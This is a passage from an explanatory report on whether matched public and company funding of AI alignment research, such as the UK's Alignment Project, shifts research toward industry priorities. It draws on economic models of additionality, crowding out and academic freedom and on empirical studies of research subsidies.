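# Whether matched public-private funding redirects alignment research toward industry priorities

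## What matched funding is and what it could change

In October 2026 the British government pledged £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic together pledged up to £200 million more in computing and model credits, model access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

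Matched funding is an arrangement in which a government and a private contributor both pay for the same research. It raises the questions of whether a company's share pays for research that would not otherwise exist, and whether it draws researchers towards problems that matter to the company's business at the expense of problems that matter mainly to everyone else. Both questions bear on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because some of the companies that help pay for it also build the systems being studied.

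### Requirements and voluntary pools

Under a matching requirement, a public funder releases money only if a private partner contributes a set share. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, applies one in its Prosperity Partnerships, a scheme for joint research by universities and businesses. In a worked example from its guidance for the 2027 competition, a project has a full economic cost, including overheads, of £625,000. The public funder pays 80% of that, or £500,000, and the business must contribute at least £500,000 of its own, which brings the total to at least £1,125,000. The public share of the total is therefore at most 44%. None of the business's contribution may come from public funds.

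Voluntary co-funding is private money that a company adds to a public fund when no rule requires it. The largest example in alignment research with published figures is probably the Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute reported that new backers had brought it to £27 million by February 2026, of which £5.6 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contribute, as do charities and public agencies from several countries. Company funding for the AI Biosecurity Lab seems to be voluntary too, since the Cabinet Office announced the companies' commitments without mentioning any rule that made the £100 million of public money depend on them.

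Matching requirements and pooled funds differ in how a company could influence the research. Under a matching requirement, a researcher must find a company that wants the particular project before applying. A researcher who applies to a pooled fund needs no company partner. Any influence a company has there comes through the fund's design: the topics on offer, the people who choose the winners, and the experiments that donated computing power makes possible. Most of the evidence on matched funding comes from schemes with a matching requirement or from plain subsidies to companies, so it applies only in part to alignment research, where most joint funding from companies and governments now appears to go through voluntary pools.

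Voluntary matching can be less voluntary in practice than it appears. The National Science Board, which sets policy for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reviewed the NSF's rules in *Investing in the Future* (2009). Universities applying for NSF grants often promised to cover some of the cost without being required to, and the promise became binding once they won the grant. The NSF told its reviewers to ignore these offers, but applicants widely believed that the offers helped them to win and felt at a disadvantage if they made none. The Board recommended a ban, and the NSF now generally prohibits such pledges and requires a match in only a few programmes.

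A company can also contribute in kind, by giving staff time, computing credits, model access or equipment instead of cash. The companies' whole share of the AI Biosecurity Lab is in kind, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. In the same month, the chipmaker Nvidia made an in-kind pledge of $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research.

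UKRI does not count in-kind contributions towards its requirement, but it defines "cash" broadly. The definition includes the salaries of company employees who work on the project and equipment that the company makes. UKRI values that equipment at manufacturing cost, not market price, because a company's own product costs it less than a customer would pay. The same gap exists for AI companies, so a single figure cannot show both what a contribution cost the company and what it was worth to the researcher. Model credits with a list price of a million pounds may cost the developer much less to supply, especially if the chips would otherwise stand idle, but a researcher who would have had to buy the credits still saves the full million.

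### Why governments want a match

The most obvious reason for funders to require matching is that it stretches their budgets. The National Science Board found that American agencies saw cost sharing as a way to fund more investigators and to run larger and longer projects than federal money alone would allow. They also took it as a sign of commitment, because an institution that has to put up its own money must decide which projects it cares about, and they used it to bring in industry. After the NSF dropped all its programme-specific matching requirements in 2004, the Board concluded that the change had hampered several programmes, in some cases leaving companies almost no incentive to take part. It asked for the requirement to be restored in three of them. The Board also admitted that there was little robust quantitative evidence for or against cost sharing.

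Expertise and access probably matter more in AI than in most fields. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it offered researchers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for experiments larger than academics can usually afford. A government could buy that computing power itself, but it would need a company's agreement to get privileged access to that company's most capable models.

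In the UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained the company's gift by saying that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions, and that outside work complements what OpenAI does internally. If that is the real motive, the company has an interest in funding research unlike its own, which would weaken the worry that its money steers research toward industry priorities. However, a press release is weak evidence of a company's motives.

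### How much of the money is new

Additionality is the extent to which funding produces research that nobody would have done without it. The idea follows from the usual economic case for subsidising research. A company can rarely keep all the benefit of its discoveries, because others learn from them or copy them. When it decides what to fund, it weighs the cost against the private value of the research, meaning its value to the company. It has no commercial reason to count the public value, meaning the value to everyone else. Some projects that would benefit society therefore go undone, and a subsidy can allow them to go ahead. *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* (Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues, 2012) argues from this that public money should go only to projects that are socially desirable and that firms would not otherwise undertake, but adds that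 identifying them is not simple.

In their review of evaluations of direct support to companies, written for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Cunningham, Gök and Laredo distinguish three kinds of additionality. Input additionality is more spending or staff. Output additionality is results that would not have existed without the support, such as new products. Behavioural additionality is a change in how the company acts, for instance in whether it works with others. More input does not guarantee more output, because a subsidy could raise spending only by bidding up the pay of scarce researchers, leaving the amount of research unchanged.

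Additionality is also a matter of degree. The Nesta review describes an evaluation of a Japanese programme for medical and welfare equipment, in which 58% of participants said their project would not have happened without support. Projects that would have gone ahead anyway would probably have been smaller, less ambitious and without collaborators. Recipients of a subsidy have an obvious reason to call it essential, so figures like the 58% are best read as upper estimates.

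Money can fail to be additional in two main ways. One is crowding out, in which public spending on research causes private spending on it to fall. The other is relabelling, in which a company presents work it already does, or would do anyway, as the new work that a scheme rewards.

Suppose a government puts £1 million into a project, a company matches it, and the total is announced as £2 million. If the company would have spent £700,000 on this work anyway, only £300,000 of its share is new, and the scheme adds £1.3 million to research. If the company also cuts £200,000 from related research elsewhere in response to the scheme, the addition falls to £1.1 million.

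| | Without the scheme | With the scheme | With the scheme and a cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Company money for this work | £700,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Change in the company's other research | £0 | £0 | −£200,000 |
| Total | £700,000 | £2,000,000 | £1,800,000 |
| New money for research | – | £1,300,000 | £1,100,000 |

In the last column, each public pound has brought in 10 pence of new company money, although the announced match was pound for pound. The company still spends slightly more than it would have without the scheme. If it had cut £400,000 elsewhere, its own research spending would have fallen by £100,000, an effect known as crowding out. The scheme would then have added only £900,000, less than the government put in. These figures also assume that the public million is itself new. If ministers took it from another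 research budget, the scheme adds even less.

Nobody outside the company can observe the £700,000. UKRI can ask a business for proof of a cash transfer or for staff time records. An auditor can use these to check that employees worked on the project, but not to find out what they would have done without the grant. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo point out that the larger the company, the harder it is to separate the effect of public support from that of its other income and parallel activities. The leading AI developers are large companies with many such activities.

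The commitment that governments look for is also in tension with additionality. A company commits most readily to work it already wants, which is also the work it is most likely to do without a grant. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary subsidies, where a government that wants a high success rate favours firms with strong research capabilities, whose best projects the firms or private investors would have financed anyway. UKRI asks its partners to show at least a year of regular joint research before they apply. This probably guards against failed partnerships but also raises the chance that some of the joint work would have continued without the grant.

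Relabelled money can still benefit the public, even though the company spends nothing extra. For example, a scheme's terms might require the company to publish work it would otherwise have kept private.

### Whether the money changes the questions

An agenda shift is a change in which problems researchers work on, caused by the source or terms of their funding. It needs separate treatment because the amount of new money does not determine whether the agenda shifts. For example, a company might give a university group £1 million that it would never have spent otherwise, on condition that the group study why chatbots refuse harmless requests. If the group drops a project on detecting deception in AI systems to take the money, the agenda has shifted, and all of the money is additional. Alternatively, the company might meet its share by listing the salaries of staff who were already doing the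 work, while the university group uses the public half to continue with the topics it would have chosen anyway. In that case, the company has added no money and has not changed the group's agenda.

Public funders, like companies, can steer research. UKRI gives priority to Prosperity Partnerships that fit the government's industrial strategy. In AI, its list of suitable projects includes work that speeds up commercialisation and work on barriers to adoption, including "safe, trustworthy and explainable AI". If researchers in such a scheme moved towards commercial topics, either the public funder's terms or the company's money could explain the move.

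Public money may also redirect companies. The Nesta review reports that evaluators of an Austrian research fund thought very large firms have many alternative projects, so a grant may decide which of them goes ahead rather than whether the firm does any research. The evaluators assumed this and did not measure it, but a rich AI company does resemble these firms more than it resembles a small firm that cannot start without help. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommended in 2006 that evaluators study how public support affects the direction of business research, as well as how much extra spending or output it produces.

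A shift in research priorities can be good. Company researchers encounter failures in deployed systems that academics may never see, and they can point academics to real problems. The shift is harmful when it displaces work of high public value that nobody else will fund.

### Where alignment research and sales overlap

Alignment research is one part of AI safety research, which also includes preventing the deliberate misuse of AI. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which aims to use AI against biological threats, falls outside alignment. The UK AI Security Institute describes alignment as developing systems that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours. It thinks today's training and control methods will probably be insufficient for more powerful future systems, and it wants contributions from fields as far apart as learning theory and cognitive science.

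Some of this work helps sell products, because customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files by mistake. In the February press release, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a remedy. The Alignment Project's launch offer also included venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions".

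Other work has little commercial value. A mathematical guarantee about systems that do not exist yet brings in no revenue this year, and once published it helps competitors just as much. A better test for hidden aims in a model could delay a launch. Many projects fall in between. For example, a technique for making a model report its own mistakes is useful to paying customers now and for human oversight later. A company may also pay for research that no customer wants because it fears an accident or new regulation, or because its staff think the work is important, so its funding choices are only a rough guide to what it can sell.

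### What evidence exists

Economic theory predicts how a company behaves when it must pay part of the cost. Researchers have tested subsidies to companies, sometimes with experiments, and have checked accounting records for relabelling. Others have studied how scientists choose their topics when funding changes. Evidence also comes from the histories of programmes in other fields that required an industry match, and from the short record of the AI programmes.

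Research on subsidies is the largest of these bodies of evidence, and its findings conflict. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues surveyed 77 quantitative studies and found that about 60% reported public subsidies adding to private research spending; the rest reported crowding out, mixed effects or nothing significant. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and many of the older studies did not adequately account for differences between firms that win subsidies and firms that do not. All of the studies measure what companies spend, not what university researchers choose to study.

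No study appears to have directly measured how matched funding affects alignment research. Doing so would require comparing alignment researchers who received jointly funded grants with similar researchers who received purely public ones, and tracking which problems both groups chose to work on over several years. The Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants only in February 2026.

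## What economic theory predicts when a company must pay part of the cost

Suppose a research project costs *c* and is worth *b* to a company. Here *b* is the project's private value, whatever the company's motives for wanting it. If *b* is at least *c*, the company will do the project without help. Now suppose a government offers to pay a share *s* of the cost if the company pays the rest. The company's bill falls to (1 − *s*)*c*, and it takes part whenever

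*b* ≥ (1 − *s*)*c*

Both worries about matched funding follow from this inequality. If a project is worth at least *c* to the company, the government subsidizes work the company would have funded anyway. If it is worth less than (1 − *s*)*c*, the company won't take part, however much the project would benefit everyone else, because the inequality does not include public value. Matching adds only the projects whose private value lies between these two thresholds.

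The threshold at *c* applies only if the company can find the money. A leading AI developer usually could, but a small firm might not.

### An example with five projects

The table lists five hypothetical alignment projects that each cost 100. Their private and public values are invented, on the assumption that the projects companies want least benefit everyone else most.

| Project | Private value | Public value | No scheme | Public share 50% | Public share 75% |
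|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: make a coding agent follow instructions | 120 | 40 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead anyway | Goes ahead anyway |
| B: reduce a chatbot's false statements | 70 | 60 | – | New | New |
| C: make a model report its own mistakes | 55 | 80 | – | New | New |
| D: test a model for hidden aims | 30 | 150 | – | – | New |
| E: prove guarantees about future systems | 5 | 200 | – | – | – |
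| Cost to the government | | | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Public value of new projects | | | 0 | 140 | 290 |

At a public share of 50%, the company takes part in every project worth at least 50 to it, which means A, B and C. The government pays 150. The 50 it spends on A only lowers the company's costs, because the company would have funded A anyway. B and C would not have happened without the public money, and their combined public value is 140.

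The government could instead spend the 150 to fund projects in full. E costs 100 and has a public value of 200, which is already more than the match produces. If a half-size version of D yields half the value, spending the remaining 50 on it brings the total to 275.

The waste on A explains only part of this gap. If the government could refuse to support A, it would pay 100 for B and C and get 140 in public benefit, but the same 100 spent on E would bring 200. E still ranks higher when the company's own benefit is counted. B and C together are worth 265 to the company and the public and cost 200, for a surplus of 65, compared with 105 for E.

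But the match does better on additionality. The government paid 150 for B and C, which amount to 200 of new research, whereas the same money spent on paying for projects in full would add at most 150. A scheme can therefore add more research than ordinary grants and still serve the public less well, because it adds different research. The match would look better in an evaluation that measured only total spending.

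If the government previously spent its 150 on E and D, the match also shifts the research agenda. Researchers working on E must now either find a company willing to pay 50 for work it values at 5, or change topic. This shift can happen without anyone at the company interfering with their work.

Raising the public share to 75% brings in D but doubles the government's bill to 300. Only half of the extra 150 goes to D. The other half goes to A, B and C, which the company had already agreed to support at a lower public share. The same 300 would have paid for C, D and E in full, with a public value of 430. The company does not support E until the public share reaches 95%, when the government pays 475 in total to start four projects that it could have funded in full for 400.

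Konrad (2025), in *Basically Trapped*, found a similar threshold in a preliminary model of a whole economy, in which companies did hardly any basic research until the government subsidised it heavily. He also reports that Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde fitted a related model to French data and found that general subsidies for private research favour applied work too much relative to basic work.

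### When the match wins

Some of these results hold for any numbers. A match with a single public share funds projects in order of their private value, highest first, and a more generous share raises the payment to projects that were already funded. Whether the match does better than paying the full cost depends on the values chosen.

Matching gets the government more new projects for the same money than paying in full only if few enough of the supported projects would have gone ahead anyway. Let *w* be the fraction that would have. The government pays *sc* for each supported project, so each new one costs it *sc*/(1 − *w*). This is less than the full cost, *c*, only if *w* is smaller than the company's share, 1 − *s*. In the example, a new project costs the government 75 when the public share is 50%. When the share is 75%, it costs 100, the same as paying in full. At the maximum public share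 in UKRI's Prosperity Partnerships, 44%, a new project costs the government less than paying in full if fewer than about 56% of the supported projects would have happened anyway.

The result also depends on whether companies want the same projects that benefit the public. Suppose the public values in the table run in the opposite order, so that A is worth 200 to the public, B 150, C 80, D 60 and E 40. The 50% match still costs 150, but B and C now have a combined public value of 230. If the government spent the same amount paying in full, the best it could do is buy B and half of C, for a public value of 190. It might easily do worse, because a government that chose the project with the highest public value would spend 100 on A, which a company would have funded anyway.

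### What a company's money reveals

The comparison with full payment has so far given the government an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it knows what each project is worth. A real grant panel may struggle to tell a promising project from a hopeless one. A company that contributes 50 of its own money shows that it thinks the project is worth at least 50 to it, and its staff may be better judges than the panel. Apart from the extra money, this information is the main argument for matching.

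A company's willingness to pay tends to rise with a project's public value when projects differ mainly in their chance of working, since a method that fails is of little use to anyone. But when projects differ mainly in who benefits, a company's refusal to pay is not evidence that the public would gain little.

If the government chose projects at random, it could expect 147 of new public value for its 150 with the values in the table, slightly more than the 140 it gets from the match. It could expect only 99 if the public values were reversed, compared with 230 from the match.

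Alignment projects differ both in their chance of success and in who would benefit. Two teams with rival methods for stopping an AI agent from deleting files differ mainly in their chance of success, so a company's choice between them is useful evidence of which method is more likely to work. If the company prefers both projects to work on a theory of future systems, that preference mostly reflects who would benefit. Matched funding therefore looks better suited to choosing among projects of one kind than to dividing a budget between kinds.

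A match could do much better if the public share varied from project to project. With the values in the table, the government needs to add only 30 to start B, 45 to start C and 70 to start D. For 145 it would get a public value of 290, more than the 275 it gets by paying in full. But only the company knows how much public money each project needs, and it gains by exaggerating. If it claims that B is worth 30 to it instead of 70, it can ask for 70 of public money instead of 30. Governments that fund drug research face a related problem, because good subsidies depend on knowing firms' private costs, which firms may misreport. Xu, Zhou and Zhu study this problem in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Government Funding Allocation in Pharmaceutical R&D*.

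### Designing a contract around hidden information

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that work even when people keep what they know to themselves. *Government Financing of R&D* (Lach, Neeman and Schankerman, 2021) uses it to find the best government loan for start-ups whose research also benefits others. In the model, the entrepreneur and private investors know how likely a project is to succeed, but the government does not. The safest projects will find private money anyway, and the riskiest are not worth doing even counting the benefits to others. The government should therefore "target the middle", but it cannot tell which projects those are.

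Under the best contract in the basic model, the entrepreneur contributes almost no money and gives up nearly all of the private return if the project succeeds. An entrepreneur with a safe project would expect to give up a large profit, so she goes to private investors instead. One with a riskier project cannot get private money, and she accepts the contract because she has almost nothing to lose. Even the small contribution deters entrepreneurs whose projects are nearly sure to fail.

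Under a matching requirement, the company pays its share whether or not the project works, so the rule excludes the projects with the lowest expected private value and admits the safest. In the model, a contribution does reveal information, but a token contribution is enough to reveal it, and a large one excludes projects that the government wants.

The answer can change if the government also cannot see how hard the entrepreneur works. An entrepreneur who must hand over nearly all her profit has little reason to make an effort. The government may then do better to ask for as much of her own money as she can afford and reduce the repayment, although these terms also attract people who would have gone ahead anyway. Lach and colleagues simulated 20 combinations of the cost of raising public money and the ratio of the research's social return to its private return. The contract with the large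 contribution did better in only three. In those three it required no repayment, which made it essentially a matched grant. In all three, social returns were at least 2.5 times as high as private returns and public money was fairly cheap to raise.

When social returns were twice private returns, a matched grant of this kind gained society at most 1 cent per dollar of public cost, and lost up to 37 cents when public money was expensive. The best contract gained between $1.60 and $2.70. Lach and colleagues suggest that governments still favour safe projects because visible successes help protect a programme's budget.

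Their loan would do little for much alignment research, because it relies on revenue from successful projects and a project like E can succeed without earning anything. The model also describes entrepreneurs who cannot pay for their own projects. A leading AI developer usually can, so needless support is more likely. The argument about effort partly applies. If a joint project depends on a company's engineers or on access to its models, a financial stake gives the company a reason to provide them properly. The stake does not affect the effort of university researchers, who have no share in the company's profits.

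### Gifts to a shared pool

Project E can win a grant from a voluntary pool even though it is worth only 5 to the company, because applicants need no company partner. The public and private gifts may add to each other, or each may replace part of the other.

Economists model such a pool as a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences applies the term to basic advances in making AI trustworthy.

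The theory starts with Warr's 1983 proof that a small transfer of wealth among the people who contribute to a public good does not change the total they provide. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended this result. The same logic applies when a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good.

Suppose two AI companies each give £10 million to an alignment fund, and nobody else contributes. Each cares about the total in the fund and about how much money it has left, but not about whose money is in the fund. The government then taxes each company £2 million and puts the £4 million into the fund. If both companies cut their gifts to £8 million, the fund still holds £20 million and each company has as much left as before. Both companies chose this outcome before the tax, so they choose it again, and the public contribution crowds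 out private money pound for pound.

For this result to hold, the transfer must stay among contributors and must not be so large that one of them stops giving (reviewed in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). Governments raise most of their money from people who do not give to alignment funds, so the strict result does not apply. However, a company that cares only about total funding would still offset most of the public money. In the model in *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014), a donor who would put 1p of every extra pound of income into a public good gives 99p less when someone else gives a pound.

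A company cannot cut its giving by more than it would have given. If it would have given £2 million without any public money, a £20 million public contribution must add at least £18 million to total funding, unless other donors also cut back. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya in which donors who support two public goods link them, so that a change in funding for one changes giving to the other. If a government funds alignment theory, for example, a company that supports both alignment theory and safety testing might move its gift to testing. Governments can also adjust to private giving. A ministry that wants a certain total spent on alignment could spend less when a company gives.

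A match is harder to offset than a fixed public contribution because it lowers the price of giving. If the government adds a pound for every pound a company gives, the company can put £2 into research for £1. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by Liu that small matching grants always make some people better off and nobody worse off if everyone is already contributing. In theory, a formal match is better than a pool at drawing new money from companies, while a pool can support projects that no company would choose.

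Complete offsetting seems rare in practice. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called the theory's predictions extreme and implausible, and traced them to the assumption that donors do not care who gives. People may also give because of guilt or social pressure, or because they enjoy giving, a motive he called "warm glow". Someone else's gift cannot satisfy these motives, so a public contribution displaces only part of a private one.

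Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this in an experiment. They paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered fire damage, and any donation bought books for that child through the American Red Cross. The experimenters also gave a fixed amount, which they then raised while reducing the participant's own money equally. Participants cut their donations by 97% of the increase when the experimenters' gift was small and by 82% when it was large. The decline fits Andreoni's theory, because once others have given a lot, a donor's remaining reason to give is increasingly the warm glow from the act of giving. Warm glow was weak overall, but the setting was unusual because each participant could see exactly what one child would receive and no fundraiser was asking for more.

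Companies do not feel a warm glow, but giving can bring them benefits that another donor's gift would not, such as a better reputation, goodwill from regulators or early contact with researchers they may want to hire. A company with these motives would not cut its gift by the full amount of a public contribution. A company might also give to influence which topics the fund supports. Another donor's money cannot replace that influence, so this gift would also tend to add to total funding, but it would be the kind most likely to shift the agenda.

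### Who should choose the approach

Researchers make many choices after a project is funded. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) analyse who should make those choices. They define academia as a place where scientists control their own research, and a company as a place where the owner can tell scientists what to do.

In the model, an idea must pass through several stages to become a product worth *V*. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative approach, which does not advance the project. Scientists do not know which they will prefer until they have studied the idea. Academics take the approach they prefer, which is the practical one with probability *α*. A company always insists on the practical approach. If taking the approach they like less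 is as bad for scientists as losing *z* in pay, the company must pay them (1 − *α*)*z* more than the academic wage to make up for their lost freedom.

At the last stage, company direction raises the chance of success from *αp* to *p*, a gain worth (1 − *α*)*pV*. This exceeds the wage premium when *pV* is greater than *z*. At an earlier stage, success earns only the chance to attempt the next stage, which is worth less than *V* because later stages cost money and can fail. Company direction is therefore worth paying for late in the process but often not early on. The best arrangement never moves a project from a company to academia.

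Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that needs ten successful stages and would be worth $10 billion. If the last nine stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success at the first stage is worth only about $10 million. The difference between paying a scientist $200,000 a year in a company and $100,000 in a university therefore matters a great deal at the first stage but hardly at all by the last. As evidence that scientists accept lower pay for freedom, Aghion and colleagues cite Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which implied pay differences of roughly 20–30%.

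Handing a project to a company too early can reduce its chance of success. In one of their numerical examples, with eight stages, the best plan keeps the first three in academia and gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, it hires fewer scientists because they cost more, and the chance falls to 4.4%. The loss can be larger when the alternative approach sometimes opens up a new line of research. A company may put all its scientists on an applied project two stages from the market and ignore a more valuable one that is five stages away. In a later paper, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues apply a model of this kind to mouse genetics and predict that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

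A company in a matched scheme can refuse to pay its share if it dislikes the university researchers' plan, even though it does not employ them. If this gives the company some of an employer's control, the model implies that matching does the most harm in early-stage research. Early-stage projects are also the most likely to have a private value below (1 − *s*)*c*, because that value comes from a small chance of a distant profit.

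### How well the model fits alignment

The argument for academic freedom seems to suit theoretical alignment work, which may be many steps from use and could lead in several directions. The argument for company control of late-stage work is less convincing, because much of the value of alignment research is public. Aghion and colleagues set aside benefits that a company cannot capture, so in their basic model a company that pursues profit also pursues the full value of the research. A test for hidden aims might be one step from use, where company control works better in the model, and still be worth little to the company.

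The wage argument also fits poorly. In the model, the supply of scientists is unlimited, and companies pay more to compensate them for lost freedom. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so their pay in companies probably owes more to competition between employers. Some alignment researchers would also choose practical work without being told to, because they think the problem is urgent. For them, *α* is close to 1, so company direction adds little cost and little focus.

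A more serious mismatch concerns equipment. The economic model assumes that academics can carry out any stage of the research if they choose to, but Schmidt Sciences reports that the leading AI laboratories currently do most of the safety research on the largest models. Academic freedom is worth less to researchers who cannot run the experiments they want to. Access to a company's models could therefore make more early-stage research possible, while giving the company influence over which experiments go ahead.

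Academic freedom does not guarantee useful research either. In the basic version of the model, the alternative to practical work is puzzle-solving with no economic value, and academics sometimes choose it. Aghion and colleagues show that modest rewards for practical work can improve on complete freedom in the early stages, because they sway scientists who mildly prefer something else without affecting those who strongly prefer it. A pooled alignment fund that publishes priority topics but lets researchers choose their methods is similar. Aghion and colleagues assume that the rewards encourage the most valuable work, but in a real fund that depends on who chooses the topics.

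## Whether subsidies and matches add research

How much research a match adds depends mainly on *w*, the fraction of supported projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Nobody can observe *w*, so economists measure something related: how much a company's own research spending changes for each pound of public money it receives. In the simple model above, where *s* is the public share of the cost, the change is

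(1 − *s* − *w*)/*s*

If the government pays half the cost of each supported project, the company's own research spending rises by £1 per public pound when all the projects are new, stays the same when half are new, and falls by £1 when none are. When none are new, public money only replaces the company's money, and total research does not grow. When half are new, total research spending grows by £1 per public pound, the same as if the government had paid for new projects in full.

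Many researchers say a subsidy shows additionality only if the company's own spending rises. This test is stricter than asking whether any of the research is new, because a subsidy that leaves the company's own spending unchanged still adds its full amount to research.

### The selection problem

Companies that win subsidies differ from companies that don't. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2000) covers Israeli manufacturers between 1990 and 1995. In 1995 the average subsidised firm spent 8.7 million shekels of its own money on research, against 1.3 million for the average unsubsidised firm. The average subsidised firm also had twice as many employees. Big firms do more research with or without a subsidy, so most of the gap in spending probably isn't due to the subsidies.

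The bias can also make a grant look harmful, because a firm that is short of cash may be more likely both to apply for one and to be cutting its research.

When Lach compared only firms that had received no subsidy the year before, the gap disappeared. New recipients spent more of their own money than the other firms in two of the five years, less in another two, and the same in the remaining year. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the sample had at most 11 new recipients in any year, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

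One way around the problem is to find a factor that affects a firm's chance of winning a grant but has no other connection with its research. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) uses agency budgets. Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), every large US research agency must spend a set percentage of its research budget on small firms. A firm whose work suits an agency with a big budget therefore has a better chance of a grant than an equally good firm whose work suits an agency with a smaller one.

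Wallsten found that the grants displaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. His article for general readers, *The R&D Boondoggle*, describes data on 513 firms that applied for development awards between 1990 and 1992. Each award was worth about $500,000 and reduced the firm's own research spending by about $530,000.

This is the best-known finding of full crowding out, but it comes from just 81 observations, because only companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish their research spending. The margin of error runs from a cut of about $80,000 per award to one of about $980,000. The estimate could also be misleading if firms in fields with large agency budgets, such as defence, were cutting research in those years for other reasons.

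Wallsten blamed the way officials chose projects. Under their guidelines, they had to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which private investors also look for. Official evaluators then surveyed only the winners and counted how many had brought a product to market. An official who backed projects that no investor would fund could expect more failures and a worse evaluation.

### A one-for-one match in Israel

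Unlike SBIR, Israel's main subsidy scheme depended on a match, which makes it one of the closest parallels to matched research funding. A government office usually paid half the budget of an approved project, and the company paid the other half. If the project led to a successful product, the company repaid the grant through royalties of 3% to 5% of the revenue. The law required the office to support every eligible proposal, and the office approved about 70% of applications.

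If every project had been new and nothing else had changed, each dollar of subsidy would have brought in a dollar of company money. Lach estimated 41 cents per dollar in the long run. Under the formula above, that implies about 30% of the subsidised work would have gone ahead anyway.

Lach's own explanation also covers a company's other projects, which it may start or drop when it takes on a subsidised one. The table shows what can happen when a government pays half the cost of a project that costs 100 and the company has another possible project that costs 40. The amounts are invented, but the cases follow Lach's.

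| Subsidised project | The company's other project | Change in company spending | Change in total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No change | +50 | +100 |
| New | Dropped | +10 | +60 |
| New | Started because of the subsidy | +90 | +140 |
| Would have gone ahead anyway | No change | −50 | 0 |
| Would have gone ahead anyway | Started with the money saved | −10 | +40 |

A company might drop its other project because it cannot hire enough engineers for both, as was the case in parts of Israeli industry at the time. It might start another because the subsidised project paid for a laboratory that both can use. In the last row, the subsidy goes to a project that did not need it but still adds 40 to research. The company was short of money and spent what it saved on more research. A company with plenty of money would already have funded the other project if it was worth doing.

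The results differ by firm size. In the journal version of his study, Lach (2002) found that one shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own, while large firms spent slightly less, though the decrease was not statistically significant. Because most of the money went to large firms, the average effect was an increase of 0.23 shekels, also not significantly different from zero. The figure for small firms is hard to take literally. A one-for-one match can account for only one of the 11 shekels, so the rest would have to come from other projects that the grant made possible, or from growth wrongly attributed to the grant.

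### Near-winners and near-losers

Wallsten suggested a better test, comparing firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the agency funds everything above 70. A project that scored 71 is probably about as good as one that scored 69, but only the first gets the money. If firms just above the cutoff later spend more on research than firms just below it, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if officials manipulate the process to put favoured applicants above the cutoff.

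It also measures the effect only for projects near the cut-off. The highest-scoring proposals may be the most likely to find money elsewhere, in which case the average grant adds less than a grant at the cut-off.

In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, Bronzini and Iachini (2014) applied the method to a programme in northern Italy and found no significant increase in investment overall. In an earlier version (2012), they reported that small firms increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while the subsidy seemed to make no difference to larger firms' investment. If recorded investment includes what the grant paid for, small firms kept their own spending steady and larger ones replaced their own money with the government's.

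Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the US Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to SBIR, the programme Wallsten had studied. A small early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, and helped most where firms were short of finance. Larger second-stage grants did little. Wallsten's firms had applied for these larger awards, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But Howell did not observe research spending, and firms can spend venture capital on many things other than research.

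*Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) may be the largest study of this kind to measure research spending itself. It covers a Czech programme that paid companies about €340 million between 2011 and 2018, typically around €200,000 per firm for a project of three or four years. Outside reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 100. In small and medium-sized firms, each euro of subsidy led to about €2.30 of additional research spending. If that total includes the subsidy, the firms added about €1.30 of their own. In large firms, total research spending did not rise, and there was evidence that the subsidies crowded out private money.

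Smaller firms kept up the extra spending after the projects ended, possibly because the same agency gave them further grants. Their sales rose for a while, but Bajgar and Srholec found no increase in patents, employment or long-term productivity, so it is unclear how much the extra spending achieved. Companies may also have relabelled other costs as research, which would make measured spending rise more than research itself did.

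Researchers could use the same method on an alignment fund that kept its reviewers' scores and followed the applicants it rejected. But the Alignment Project's first round had only 60 grants, so very few projects would be close enough to the funding cutoff to compare.

### Company size and AI developers

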